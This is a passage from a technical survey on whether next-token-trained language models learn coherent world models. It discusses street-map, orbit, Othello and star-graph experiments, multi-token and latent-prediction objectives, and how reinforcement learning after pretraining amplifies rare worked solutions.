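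The compression test compares two routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination, and measures how consistently the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test compares two different situations. Some continuations are legal in only one of them, and the test measures how many of these the model identifies. In the detour test, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones and counted how often it still completed a valid route.

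| Training routes | Tokens | Weights | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Varied shortest paths | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A perfect model would score 1 on compression and distinction. All three models predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route between 97% of new pairs of places. But replacing 1% of its turns reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

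The model trained on random walks handled detours well, but it still seemed to lack a coherent map. When the researchers reconstructed a map from its routes, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors did not explain this, because the reconstruction was much more accurate when they used routes from the true map with random errors added at the same rate.

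### A good map with unreliable position-finding

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, published two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activity and found a faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time. Given an intersection and a legal turn, a probe found the correct next intersection in 89% of cases, including at intersections left out of the probe's training.

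The model also used this information. The researchers edited its activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection next to the destination. Across 200 such edits, the model made the correct final turn from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they substituted a random intersection. A separate part of its activity represented the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant places.

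According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model made errors because it lost track of its position on the map. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can interfere, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one. The signal was especially weak when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1% of the training distribution, compared with 5.4% of positions in the routes used for the reconstruction. Errors in such rare positions barely affect the average loss, so training did little to correct them.

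This explains much of the failure, but not all. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. The models trained on shortest paths did much worse. Their activity reliably identified only 13 to 17% of intersections, so the original criticism still applies to them.

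### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied a transfer test to planetary motion. They trained a model with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens that recorded the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

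$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and $r$ is the distance between them.

The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found five different laws, all nonsensical, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

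The comparison gives that predictor an advantage, because a planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun. Even a physicist couldn't work out the size of the force from positions alone. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test orbit in the tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the resulting law was still wrong.

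Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the way the original model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training the tokens for two neighbouring positions were no more alike than any others. The model had to learn from examples which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate. In smaller experiments, the error in the learned map depended on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of position tokens $V$ as

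$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

where $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect map. By this formula, a tenfold finer grid needs about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues then gave models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training so that the models learned to correct small errors. When a model could use 100 past positions, its activity encoded the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). When it could use only two, $R^2$ rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

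Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them with a force. The model with the longer history had learned Kepler's ellipses, which are real structure, though not the structure the researchers wanted. It predicted future positions, which were all the loss scored, better than the model that encoded the force, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's description fails as a basis for new physics problems, but the loss did not test this. However, the reply used probes rather than transfer tests, and every planet in it orbited a sun of the same mass, so its version of the force law was simpler than the original.

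### Learning only what the next move needs

Vafa and colleagues also used transfer tests on models trained on Othello. When they fine-tuned one model to predict the whole board, it often predicted the wrong board, but one that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. More generally, the models treated two boards as similar if they allowed the same next moves. We would expect this if training teaches a model to distinguish boards mainly when the difference affects the next token.

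Even so, the models had learned something general about the board. When tuned to identify which player had more discs, a transformer pretrained on game transcripts was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one tuned from random weights.

Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the street-map model, which represented 91% of intersections most like others with the same legal turns. When they followed a smaller model through training, it first grouped intersections by their legal turns and only later learned to tell them apart. Grouping may be an early stage of learning the full map. Grouping also made some errors harmless, because if the model mistook one intersection for another with the same legal turns, its next turn would still be legal.

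### Fractured and factored representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that a network can produce perfect outputs from badly organised knowledge. In what they call a fractured entangled representation, a network handles a single concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and mechanisms for unrelated concepts interfere with one another. Ideally, a network would have one reusable mechanism for each concept and keep the mechanisms for unrelated concepts separate.

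Their main example is a picture of a skull. A small network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws one picture. On the website Picbreeder, people bred such networks by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked from random variations, and one result was a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but new random weights, to draw the same picture.

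The bred network and its trained copy produce skull images that look identical. The skull's symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network, but only at the output of the trained copy. Changing a single weight in the bred network can alter the mouth while leaving the rest of the skull intact, whereas changing single weights in the trained copy distorts the whole picture.

The comparison shows that very different mechanisms can produce identical outputs, but it is weak evidence about language models. The copy was trained on every pixel, so it never had to apply a rule to a new case. Breeding also favoured networks in which small changes gave recognisable pictures, and the researchers tested for this same property by changing weights.

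Kumar and colleagues offer little evidence from language models. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong each time. They acknowledge that such inconsistencies can fade in larger models, but argue that the underlying fracture could remain.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found the opposite tendency in models trained to predict tokens. They ran five hidden processes at once and combined their outputs into a single token at each step, so the five parts were not visible in any token. A model could track every combination of hidden states together, which would take 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which would take 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in a model's activity. Results were similar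 for models with enough dimensions to track all the combinations.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately became slightly less accurate. Within a few hundred steps, the models still settled on a representation with about 10 dimensions. With a lot of noise, they later expanded it, which improved their predictions. Gradient descent therefore doesn't always produce a fractured representation, and can even favour a tidy one that is less accurate. But each hidden process affected every token in these experiments, so the results don't show what happens to rare structure.

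*Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up to work by Kumar and colleagues, proposes encouraging tidier representations directly by adding a loss that rewards a network when a second network can compress its activity.

### When does good prediction leave a patchwork?

A model that has learned a patchwork of rules can predict almost perfectly if its training data rarely include cases where those rules disagree with the real process. For example, the shortest routes through a street map contain only efficient turns, so a model can predict them well without learning where the other turns lead. Random walks include many more of those other turns.

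The variety of routes made more difference than model size or the amount of data. The model trained on varied shortest paths had 17 times as many weights and 14 times as many tokens as the one trained on shortest paths, but it did no better on compression. The random-walk model was the same size as the varied-paths model and had less than three times its data, yet its compression score was ten times as high. Beckmann and colleagues also concluded that data mattered most. Their random-walk model with layers about a quarter as wide completed 96.7% of rides without an illegal turn, compared with 91.5% for the larger one.

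Othello seems to show the same pattern, but the comparison is less clear. Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models in the street-map study. The model trained on random games passed their tests, while the one trained on championship games failed. The amount of data may explain some of the difference, since the two collections described in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) contain about 24 million random games and 133,000 championship games.

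Changing the objective has helped less. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on shortest paths to predict up to eight tokens at once, and added losses on the models' internal activity. The compression score rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. Beckmann and colleagues tested a model that also learned to predict its own next internal state. A probe recovered 95% of its street connections, up from 82%, but its compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.56.

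Larger size helped in the planning experiments, where small models fell back on the more common article. Size may therefore help a model use the evidence in its training data, but it can't replace missing evidence. For a language model, the equivalent of a random walk is text that applies the same rule in many settings. Such text is plentiful for basic arithmetic but scarce for a rarely used proof technique.

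## Why does training settle on shortcuts, and do other objectives prevent it?

A street-map model can rely on a patchwork of rules when its training routes rarely reveal where those rules fail. But a model can also settle on a shortcut when every training example contains a step that the shortcut can't handle. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a puzzle that a person could solve in seconds.

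### A path through a small graph

In a star graph, several paths lead out from one central node and never meet. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, then the start and the goal, and must write the path between them.

Suppose the two paths are 7→5→2→8 and 7→3→9→4, and the goal is 8. The prompt might list the connections as 3→9, 7→5, 2→8, 9→4, 7→3, 5→2. The easiest way to solve the puzzle is to work backwards from 8. Only 2 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 2, and 7 leads to 5, so the answer is 7, 5, 2, 8.

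Under teacher forcing, the model receives the true earlier nodes whenever it predicts the next one. After the start node, it makes three predictions.

| Node to predict | Path shown so far | Easiest method | Loss with that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Guess between 5 and 3 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 7, 5 | Find the connection that starts at 5 | 0 bits |
| 8 | 7, 5, 2 | Find the connection that starts at 2 | 0 bits |

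A model that has learned to look up the latest node in the list can predict every step except the first without knowing where the path is going. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

The first step occurs in every example, so rarity does not explain the failure. Getting this step right would save 1 bit on a third of the predictions, far more than almost any single skill saves on web text. If only frequency and bits saved determined what a model learns first, it would learn this step early.

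### Why the first step gets no useful signal

To choose the first step, the model must combine several operations, each of which moves one node back from the goal. If it gets one wrong, it ends up at an arbitrary node, and its guess is no better than chance. Suppose the path requires four operations and the model could try ten at each stage. Only one of the 10,000 combinations lowers the loss, and getting three operations right is no better than getting none right. Under assumptions like these, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of operations.

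The lookup shortcut predicts the later nodes perfectly, so they no longer provide any error to learn from. Without the shortcut, they could have helped, because each one is the result of an intermediate operation.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and a non-transformer model, Mamba, on 200,000 graphs. The models eventually fitted the training graphs perfectly, presumably by memorising the first steps. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right path about as often as chance, half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. The researchers trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes over the data, which makes it less likely that training ended too early to see a late, grokking-like improvement.

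To confirm that the models relied on lookup, the researchers supplied a random first step. The models almost always followed the path from that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, except on graphs with many paths.

Two changes to the training helped. One was to have the models write the path backwards, from goal to start, and even those trained from scratch then learned the task. The order matters because the reversed path has no hard first step. The models were still trained on next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so neither the architecture nor the loss makes the puzzle impossible.

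The other change, called teacherless training, replaces the revealed path with a meaningless repeated token, so the model must predict the whole path from the graph alone. In most cases this was so hard that the models could not fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and generalised. In one such case the later nodes became accurate first, which suggests that the model had learned to work backwards.

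### Errors that build up are a different problem

Critics of next-token prediction often argue that a small chance of error at each token adds up, so a long answer is likely to contain at least one mistake. This argument assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well when the text so far is correct. If it has, a procedure that detects mistakes and backtracks could still recover a good answer.

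In the star graph, the model has not learned to choose the first step. When it chooses wrongly, it follows the wrong path without further error. A checker could still recover the right path by rejecting any path that ends in the wrong place and making the model try a different first step, although Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no checking procedure could recover a plan from such a model. With two paths, this takes at most two attempts. But a problem with twenty hidden two-way choices could take about a million, so checking is a poor substitute for learning to plan.

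### What one extra token changes

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens from the same prefix. In the example graph, a model that predicts two tokens at once must predict both 5 and 2 when it has seen only the start node. It can't find 2 by looking up the connection from 5, because it hasn't seen 5.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on star graphs with two paths of five nodes. Next-token models stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of their size or the amount of training data. A model with 16 million weights, trained to predict one extra token, reached 100% with half a million examples. It used only its next-token output at test time, so the benefit came from training.

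Predicting an extra token helps for reasons beyond disabling the shortcut. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing the star with a binary tree, in which the path forks at every intermediate node, so knowing the previous node is never enough to choose the next one. Next-token models started to learn this task and improved with more data or more weights. One likely reason is that the tree also contains easy versions of the problem, since a model near the goal has to look only a step or two ahead. With no shortcut to disable, multi-token models still did better in most settings, especially when data or weights were scarce.

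Huang and colleagues found another part of it by analysing a two-layer transformer on the smallest version of the star graph, with two paths of three nodes. Here the second token ahead is always the goal, which the prompt gives just before the start node. The error on that token reaches the first layer without passing through the second, and trains it to look one position back. That position holds the goal when the model is at the end of the prompt, and within a listed connection it holds the node that leads to the current one. The second layer can then find the goal in the list and retrieve the node before it, which is the answer to the hard first step.

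In next-token training, the first layer receives its error signal only through the second, which has learned nothing at the start and averages over every position. The correct node appears somewhere in the list of connections, but never where the goal is given, so the signal pushes the first layer away from attending to the goal. The network can represent the backward solution in both cases, but it doesn't learn it through next-token training.

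The proof covers a simplified network that starts with all its attention weights at zero and a graph so small that predicting one extra token reaches the goal. But the researchers found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on larger star graphs. However, in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that predicting one extra token failed to generalise on star graphs with longer paths, and that even four extra tokens did not solve the longest paths they tried. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) let models predict far enough ahead to reach the goal, but with 200,000 examples the models still did not solve every type of graph.

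#### Two harder puzzles

Huang and colleagues also tested two tasks in which early choices restrict later ones. In 3-SAT, the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. In Countdown, it must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, one way to reach 49 from 2, 5, 7 and 30 is 7 × 2 = 14, 14 + 30 = 44, 44 + 5 = 49.

| Tokens predicted at once | 3-SAT accuracy | Countdown accuracy |
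|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 60.3% |
| 2 | 28.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 63.2% |
| 4 | 63.1% | 62.1% |
| 5 | 82.8% | 62.8% |
| 6 | 82.0% | 63.2% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 64.9% |

The new objective produces a very large gain on 3-SAT, but only with more than one extra token. On Countdown, one extra token made no difference and six added less than five points. Planning helps on both tasks, so a need for planning does not by itself predict how much the new objective will help. Whether next-token training has already found a partial solution, as it evidently had for Countdown, probably matters more.

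### Multi-token prediction on code and ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that real text may contain similar traps, though they note that this would be hard to test. Their example is a story that presents a conflict, then a backstory, and finally a resolution that depends on the backstory. The story's author needs to have the backstory in mind before writing the conflict. A model that sees the first two parts during training can learn to predict the resolution by simple deduction, and may never learn to plan the parts together.

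The idea of predicting further ahead is older than the star graph. Qi, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *ProphetNet*, trained a model to predict several tokens at each step so that it would plan ahead and not overfit to strong local correlations. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, ran the first large tests on models of the GPT type. Their models share most of their layers but have $n$ separate output heads, one for each future position. The loss adds up the errors of all the heads:

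$$L_n=-\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(x_{t+i}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability from the head that predicts the token $i$ positions ahead. With $n=1$, this is ordinary next-token prediction. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed a shared layer for every head they added.

The experiments compared models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion weights, trained on at least 91 billion tokens of code. The smallest multi-token models did worse than next-token models of the same size, but the larger ones did better. At 13 billion weights, the multi-token model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks.

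Results were mixed for models with 7 billion weights. After training on 200 billion tokens of code, predicting four tokens instead of one raised first-attempt accuracy on MBPP from 30.0% to 33.8%, but lowered it on APPS, a harder benchmark, from 2.8% to 1.6%. After training on a trillion tokens, in four passes over the data, the gain on MBPP had shrunk to 2.4 points and the small gain on HumanEval had disappeared.

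The method helped even less on ordinary language. A 7-billion-weight model that predicted two tokens at once matched the next-token model on six multiple-choice tests, and one that predicted four did slightly worse. After tuning, both wrote better summaries than the next-token model, but this advantage shrank with more pretraining. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two-token model was clearly ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but behind it after 500 billion. The four-token model was behind at both points.

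#### More weight for decisions

Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that multi-token prediction works partly because it gives more weight to tokens that determine what follows. Suppose a text contains one unpredictable choice, and everything after it is easy to predict once the choice is known. The choice makes one prediction hard for a next-token model, but six for a model that predicts three tokens at a time: all three made just before the choice, two of those made one position earlier, and one of those made the position before that. In general, when a model predicts $n$ tokens at a time, the choice counts $n(n+1)/2$ times in the loss and an inconsequential token counts $n$ times, so with four tokens the counts are ten and four.

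This addresses the worry about rare, important steps, because the weight no longer depends only on how often a token appears. But the method gives extra weight to any token that helps predict its neighbours, even if a reader wouldn't care about it. A character's randomly chosen name would get extra weight if it recurred in the next few words. And the consequences of a decision in a proof may appear only hundreds of tokens later, far outside a four-token window.

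Another experiment suggests that training models to predict two tokens speeds up learning. Gloeckle and colleagues tested whether small models could complete a two-token name that had appeared earlier in a story. With 30 million weights or fewer, models that predicted two tokens did much better than models that predicted one, but the advantage was gone at 100 million weights. When the models were trained on a more varied mix of books and stories, only the smallest still benefited. In this case, a larger model or better data could replace the new objective.

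*Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict the next token already contain a large amount of information about later tokens, and uses further tuning to make them generate several tokens at once. Because the models already have this information, a multi-token objective has less to add.

### Predicting a summary of what follows

Adding a head for every future token soon becomes impractical, and many of those tokens are unpredictable. Several groups have therefore tried training models to predict a more compact description of the upcoming text. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists versions that predict the order of upcoming tokens or a concept that spans several of them.

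Mahajan and colleagues tested two kinds of summary. The simpler one is the unordered set of words in an upcoming stretch of text. A model trained to predict this set solved the longer star graphs perfectly, because it had to identify every node on the path before seeing them. But the benefit disappeared on sequences where most of the upcoming tokens were unrelated to the current ones.

For the other kind, the researchers trained a second model to read text backwards and used its internal activity as the summary. The backward model keeps mainly what helps to predict the current token. The table compares models with 8 billion weights, each trained on a trillion tokens. The multi-token model predicts one extra token. They allowed 16 attempts on the mathematics and code problems.

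| Test | Next token | Multi-token | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.8% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 53.1% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2% | 30.9% | 35.1% |
| MBPP (code) | 65.7% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 47.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |

The summary method beat multi-token prediction on five of the six tests and tied on the other. Compared with next-token prediction, it did better on science and code, but its lead on MATH was within the margin of error and it was slightly behind on GSM8K. Most of its gains over next-token prediction were small for a model with 3 billion weights trained on 250 billion tokens.

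It also takes about twice as much compute to train because of the backward model. Mahajan and colleagues gave every method the same text but left the backward model's compute out of the comparison. They argue that this is reasonable now that text is scarcer than computing power. Their comparison does not show whether a developer would do better to use the extra compute on a larger next-token model.

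### Predicting the model's own next state

Teoh and colleagues proposed NextLat, a method whose training target requires less computation. It adds a small network that predicts the model's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if the model predicts both the next token and the next state perfectly, its state must contain everything in the past that is useful for predicting the future. Ordinary next-token training does not guarantee this, because a transformer can always look up earlier tokens.

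NextLat solved nearly all the star graphs. On the random-walk version of the Manhattan street map, it raised the compression score, which measures whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike, to 0.71 from the next-token model's 0.65. It also raised the share of valid routes under heavy random detours from 85% to 95%, though multi-token prediction did equally well on detours. The next-token model had trained for six passes over the data, whereas Vafa and colleagues had measured a compression score of 0.50 after one pass, so more training may have improved the model's map more than the new objective did.

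On web text, the benefit nearly disappeared. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The better version of NextLat averaged 59.2% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.8% for next-token training, and its next-token predictions were slightly worse. Multi-token prediction did not improve the average. NextLat's clearest practical benefit was speed. Its small network can draft several tokens for the main model to check, which made generation up to 3.3 times as fast.

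#### LightMTP

*LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, October 2026) compared six approaches in models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion weights, a size at which multi-token prediction had often failed to help. The paper's own method makes the model predict its internal states at future positions without seeing the tokens in between. It adds at most 1% more weights and needs no second model.

| Method | Average on general tests |
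|---|---|
| Next token | 40.4% |
| Multi-token, full version from Gloeckle and colleagues | 39.3% |
| Multi-token, simpler version from Gloeckle and colleagues | 39.9% |
| Multi-token, DeepSeek's version | 35.8% |
| Learned summary | 40.3% |
| LightMTP, four tokens ahead | 40.3% |
| LightMTP, ten tokens ahead | 40.6% |

The multi-token methods scored lower than next-token prediction even though they trained on 12 to 21% more text. LightMTP avoided this drop but showed no measurable gain, because its best score is within the variation between training runs. DeepSeek designed its method for far larger models, so the method's poor result here may not apply to them.

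On Countdown, however, LightMTP scored up to 56.7%, compared with 46.4% for next-token training. After each equation, Czinczoll and colleagues checked whether the target was still reachable with the numbers left. LightMTP and the multi-token models kept it reachable more often, which is good evidence that they had planned ahead. By contrast, Teoh and colleagues found that their next-token models often reached the last equation with no way to hit the target and wrote a false equation.

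The Countdown results from the three groups look less contradictory when placed side by side.

| Study | Next token | Best multi-token | Best prediction of internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 60.3% | 64.9% | – |
| Teoh and colleagues | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Czinczoll and colleagues | 46.4% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

The best scores in each study fall between 58 and 65%, while the next-token scores range from 33 to 60%. The groups used different models and test conditions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the new objectives help mostly in setups where next-token training did badly.

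LightMTP also improved code, but the errors it removed were mostly superficial. After tuning, its better version solved 23% of MBPP problems within ten attempts, compared with 15% for next-token training. All the look-ahead methods produced fewer failures from bad syntax or undefined names. Czinczoll and colleagues conclude that such training improves local consistency but not necessarily the model's understanding of the task. LightMTP's small lead on GSM8K came partly from following the requested answer format.

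### Giving some tokens more weight

A developer can also keep the next-token target and change how much each token counts. Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Rho-1 only on selected tokens. They first trained a reference model on cleaner text, then selected the tokens on which the new model's loss exceeded the reference model's by the most. The method skips tokens that both models predict well, such as a comma, or badly, such as a random typing error. It would select a step in a proof if the reference model predicts it well and the new model doesn't. This targets useful but unlearned patterns more directly than multi-token prediction does, but only if the reference model has already learned them.

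*Diversity or Precision?* tests a milder change. It treats next-token prediction as a game in which the model draws a token and receives a reward of $1/p$ if it is correct, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A correct token comes up with probability $p$, so its expected reward is always 1, and ordinary cross-entropy treats every position alike. The paper raises the reward to the power $(1-p)^\beta$, which gives a position the relative weight

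$$w(p)=p^{\,1-(1-p)^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta$ at zero, every weight is 1. With $\beta$ at −0.25, a token that the model gives a 50% probability gets a weight of 1.14, while one at 1% gets about 1.01. This setting therefore adds weight mainly to tokens with a moderate probability, and hardly any to tokens with a very low one.

The paper tested this on models with up to 20 billion weights, 1 billion of them active for any one token, and 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Negative values of $\beta$ gave better results than ordinary cross-entropy as models grew, and the advantage was consistent on both knowledge and reasoning during a further 100 billion tokens of training. A positive value, which keeps the model's predictions more spread out, gave no consistent benefit. The negative setting also prepared models better for later reinforcement learning. Average prediction quality was about the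 same in every version. The benefit seems to have come from making the model's predictions more concentrated, and it did not require more weight on rare tokens.

### A better target or an easier search?

A perfect next-token predictor would also predict several tokens ahead perfectly, because the probability of any sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities. In the star graph, next-token loss is already lowest for a model that always finds the right path. Multi-token prediction changes how easily training reaches that solution, so its gains on star graphs, trees and 3-SAT are best explained by easier optimisation. The success of training on reversed paths supports this explanation, since it required no new loss.

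For code and ordinary text, the cause is harder to identify. A model with limited capacity can't learn everything, so an objective that gives more weight to consequential tokens may change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. Gains that vanish with more data or a larger model suggest faster learning. The gains on code grew with model size up to 13 billion weights, which is consistent with better use of capacity, but they also shrank with more training. No experiment at this scale has separated faster learning from better use of capacity.

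Iyer, Somani and colleagues argue in *Beyond Tokens* that token-level loss is the wrong objective because it treats a valid paraphrase as an error and so favours surface form over meaning. This is less of a problem over a large corpus, where the best predictor gives each wording a probability that matches how often writers use it in that context. But the model must still use some of its capacity to predict which words a writer will choose.

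Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, avoid this by training a text model to give two descriptions of the same scene similar internal representations. Because the descriptions are worded differently, training does not reward representing the wording, at least under the idealised conditions of their proof. They measured how closely the representations matched those of DINOv2, a model trained only on images. With 21.6 million training samples, their method matched DINOv2 about as well as next-token prediction did with 900 million samples from the same collection. A version with 109 million weights and more training matched DINOv2 better than every language model they tested, including one with 72 billion weights.

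This is the strongest evidence that a different target can be better, but for a narrower purpose. Similarity to an image model does not measure reasoning, and the trained model does not generate text by itself. The method also needs two independent descriptions of the same thing, which are common for photographs but probably scarce for a rarely used proof technique.

No alternative appears to have replaced next-token prediction in frontier pretraining. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) sorts the alternatives into five families, including models that plan before they write and models that refine a whole passage at once, but still describes next-token prediction as dominant. Czinczoll and colleagues called it the standard pretraining objective in October 2026. Leading developers of closed models publish little about their training losses,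 so some may use additions unknown to outsiders.

Multi-token prediction has come closest to general use. Mahajan and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 among the large systems that use it, though DeepSeek-V3 predicts only one extra token, according to Czinczoll and colleagues. These systems use it alongside next-token loss. It can also speed up generation, which gives developers a reason to include it even if the model learns nothing more from it.

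## Can reinforcement learning recover what next-token training neglects?

Developers can also keep the pretraining loss as it is and train the model on different text afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A method that was rare in the corpus can become common in these answers if the model sometimes uses it and it works.

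### Parity with rare worked solutions

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with a common kind of solution and a rare one. The input is a string of $d$ random bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product, called the parity. A share $p$ of the training examples include a worked solution, which lists the running product after each bit. For the bits −1, +1, −1, −1, the worked solution is −1, −1, +1, −1, and the last number is the answer. The other examples give only the answer.

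Bare answers are very hard to learn from because flipping any single bit reverses the parity, so a model that uses 49 of 50 bits does no better than one that guesses. Worked solutions are easier to learn from because each number is just the previous one multiplied by the next bit. Even a shallow transformer can represent the parity function, so capacity is not the obstacle. With 11 or 12 bits, models trained on next-token prediction sometimes learned to give the answer in one step after a very long time, but longer strings soon required an impractical number of examples.

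With 50 bits and $p$ at 0.25, the model was still at chance after about 10 million examples when it always wrote its most probable next token (greedy decoding). The researchers then switched to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on the final answer. Within a few dozen updates, each on 64 responses, accuracy rose to nearly 100%, and the typical response grew from one number to 50.

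The model had in fact learned the rare method during pretraining. When the researchers drew tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, it wrote a correct worked solution about 25% of the time and guessed otherwise. Its accuracy was therefore

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

or 62.5%. Greedy decoding hid this, because the model's single most probable output was a guess.

### Why the threshold is one third

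A worked solution always starts by repeating the first bit, $x_1$, and a bare answer equals $x_1$ half the time. The first token is therefore $x_1$ with probability $(1+p)/2$. This is more than half, so a greedy model writes $x_1$ first, however rare worked solutions are.

It must then either continue or stop. Given that the first token was $x_1$, the chance that a worked solution is under way is

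$$\frac{p}{p+\frac{1-p}{2}}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A greedy model continues only if this chance is more than a half, which requires $4p > 1+p$, or $p > 1/3$. When $p$ is 0.25, the chance is 0.4, so the model stops after copying the first bit and is right half the time. In experiments with strings of 25 bits, greedy accuracy did jump from about 50% to nearly perfect when $p$ was about one third.

The model gives worked solutions the same share of probability as they have in the training data, but greedy decoding never uses them.

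### How a filter doubles the odds

The effect of the reward is easiest to see in STaR, the simplest of the three methods that Tsilivis and colleagues tried. The model answers many problems, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. Every worked solution passes the filter, but only half of the guesses do. The share of worked solutions becomes

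$$p' = \frac{p}{p+\frac{1-p}{2}} = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = 2\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round doubles the odds of a worked solution. One round raises a share of 0.25 (odds of 1 to 3) to 0.4 (odds of 2 to 3). This is above one third, so in principle one round is enough.

| Worked solutions at the start | Rounds needed to pass one third |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1 |
| 10% | 3 |
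| 1% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 9 |
| 1 in a million | 19 |

This form of training still uses cross-entropy loss, but it changes how often the useful method appears in the text. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct for rarity without a new theory of how valuable each token is.

The factor of two comes from how often a guess succeeds. If the rare method works with probability $a$ and the common one with probability $b$, each round multiplies the odds of the rare method relative to the common one by $a/b$, so a rare method that works no better than the common one does not become more common.

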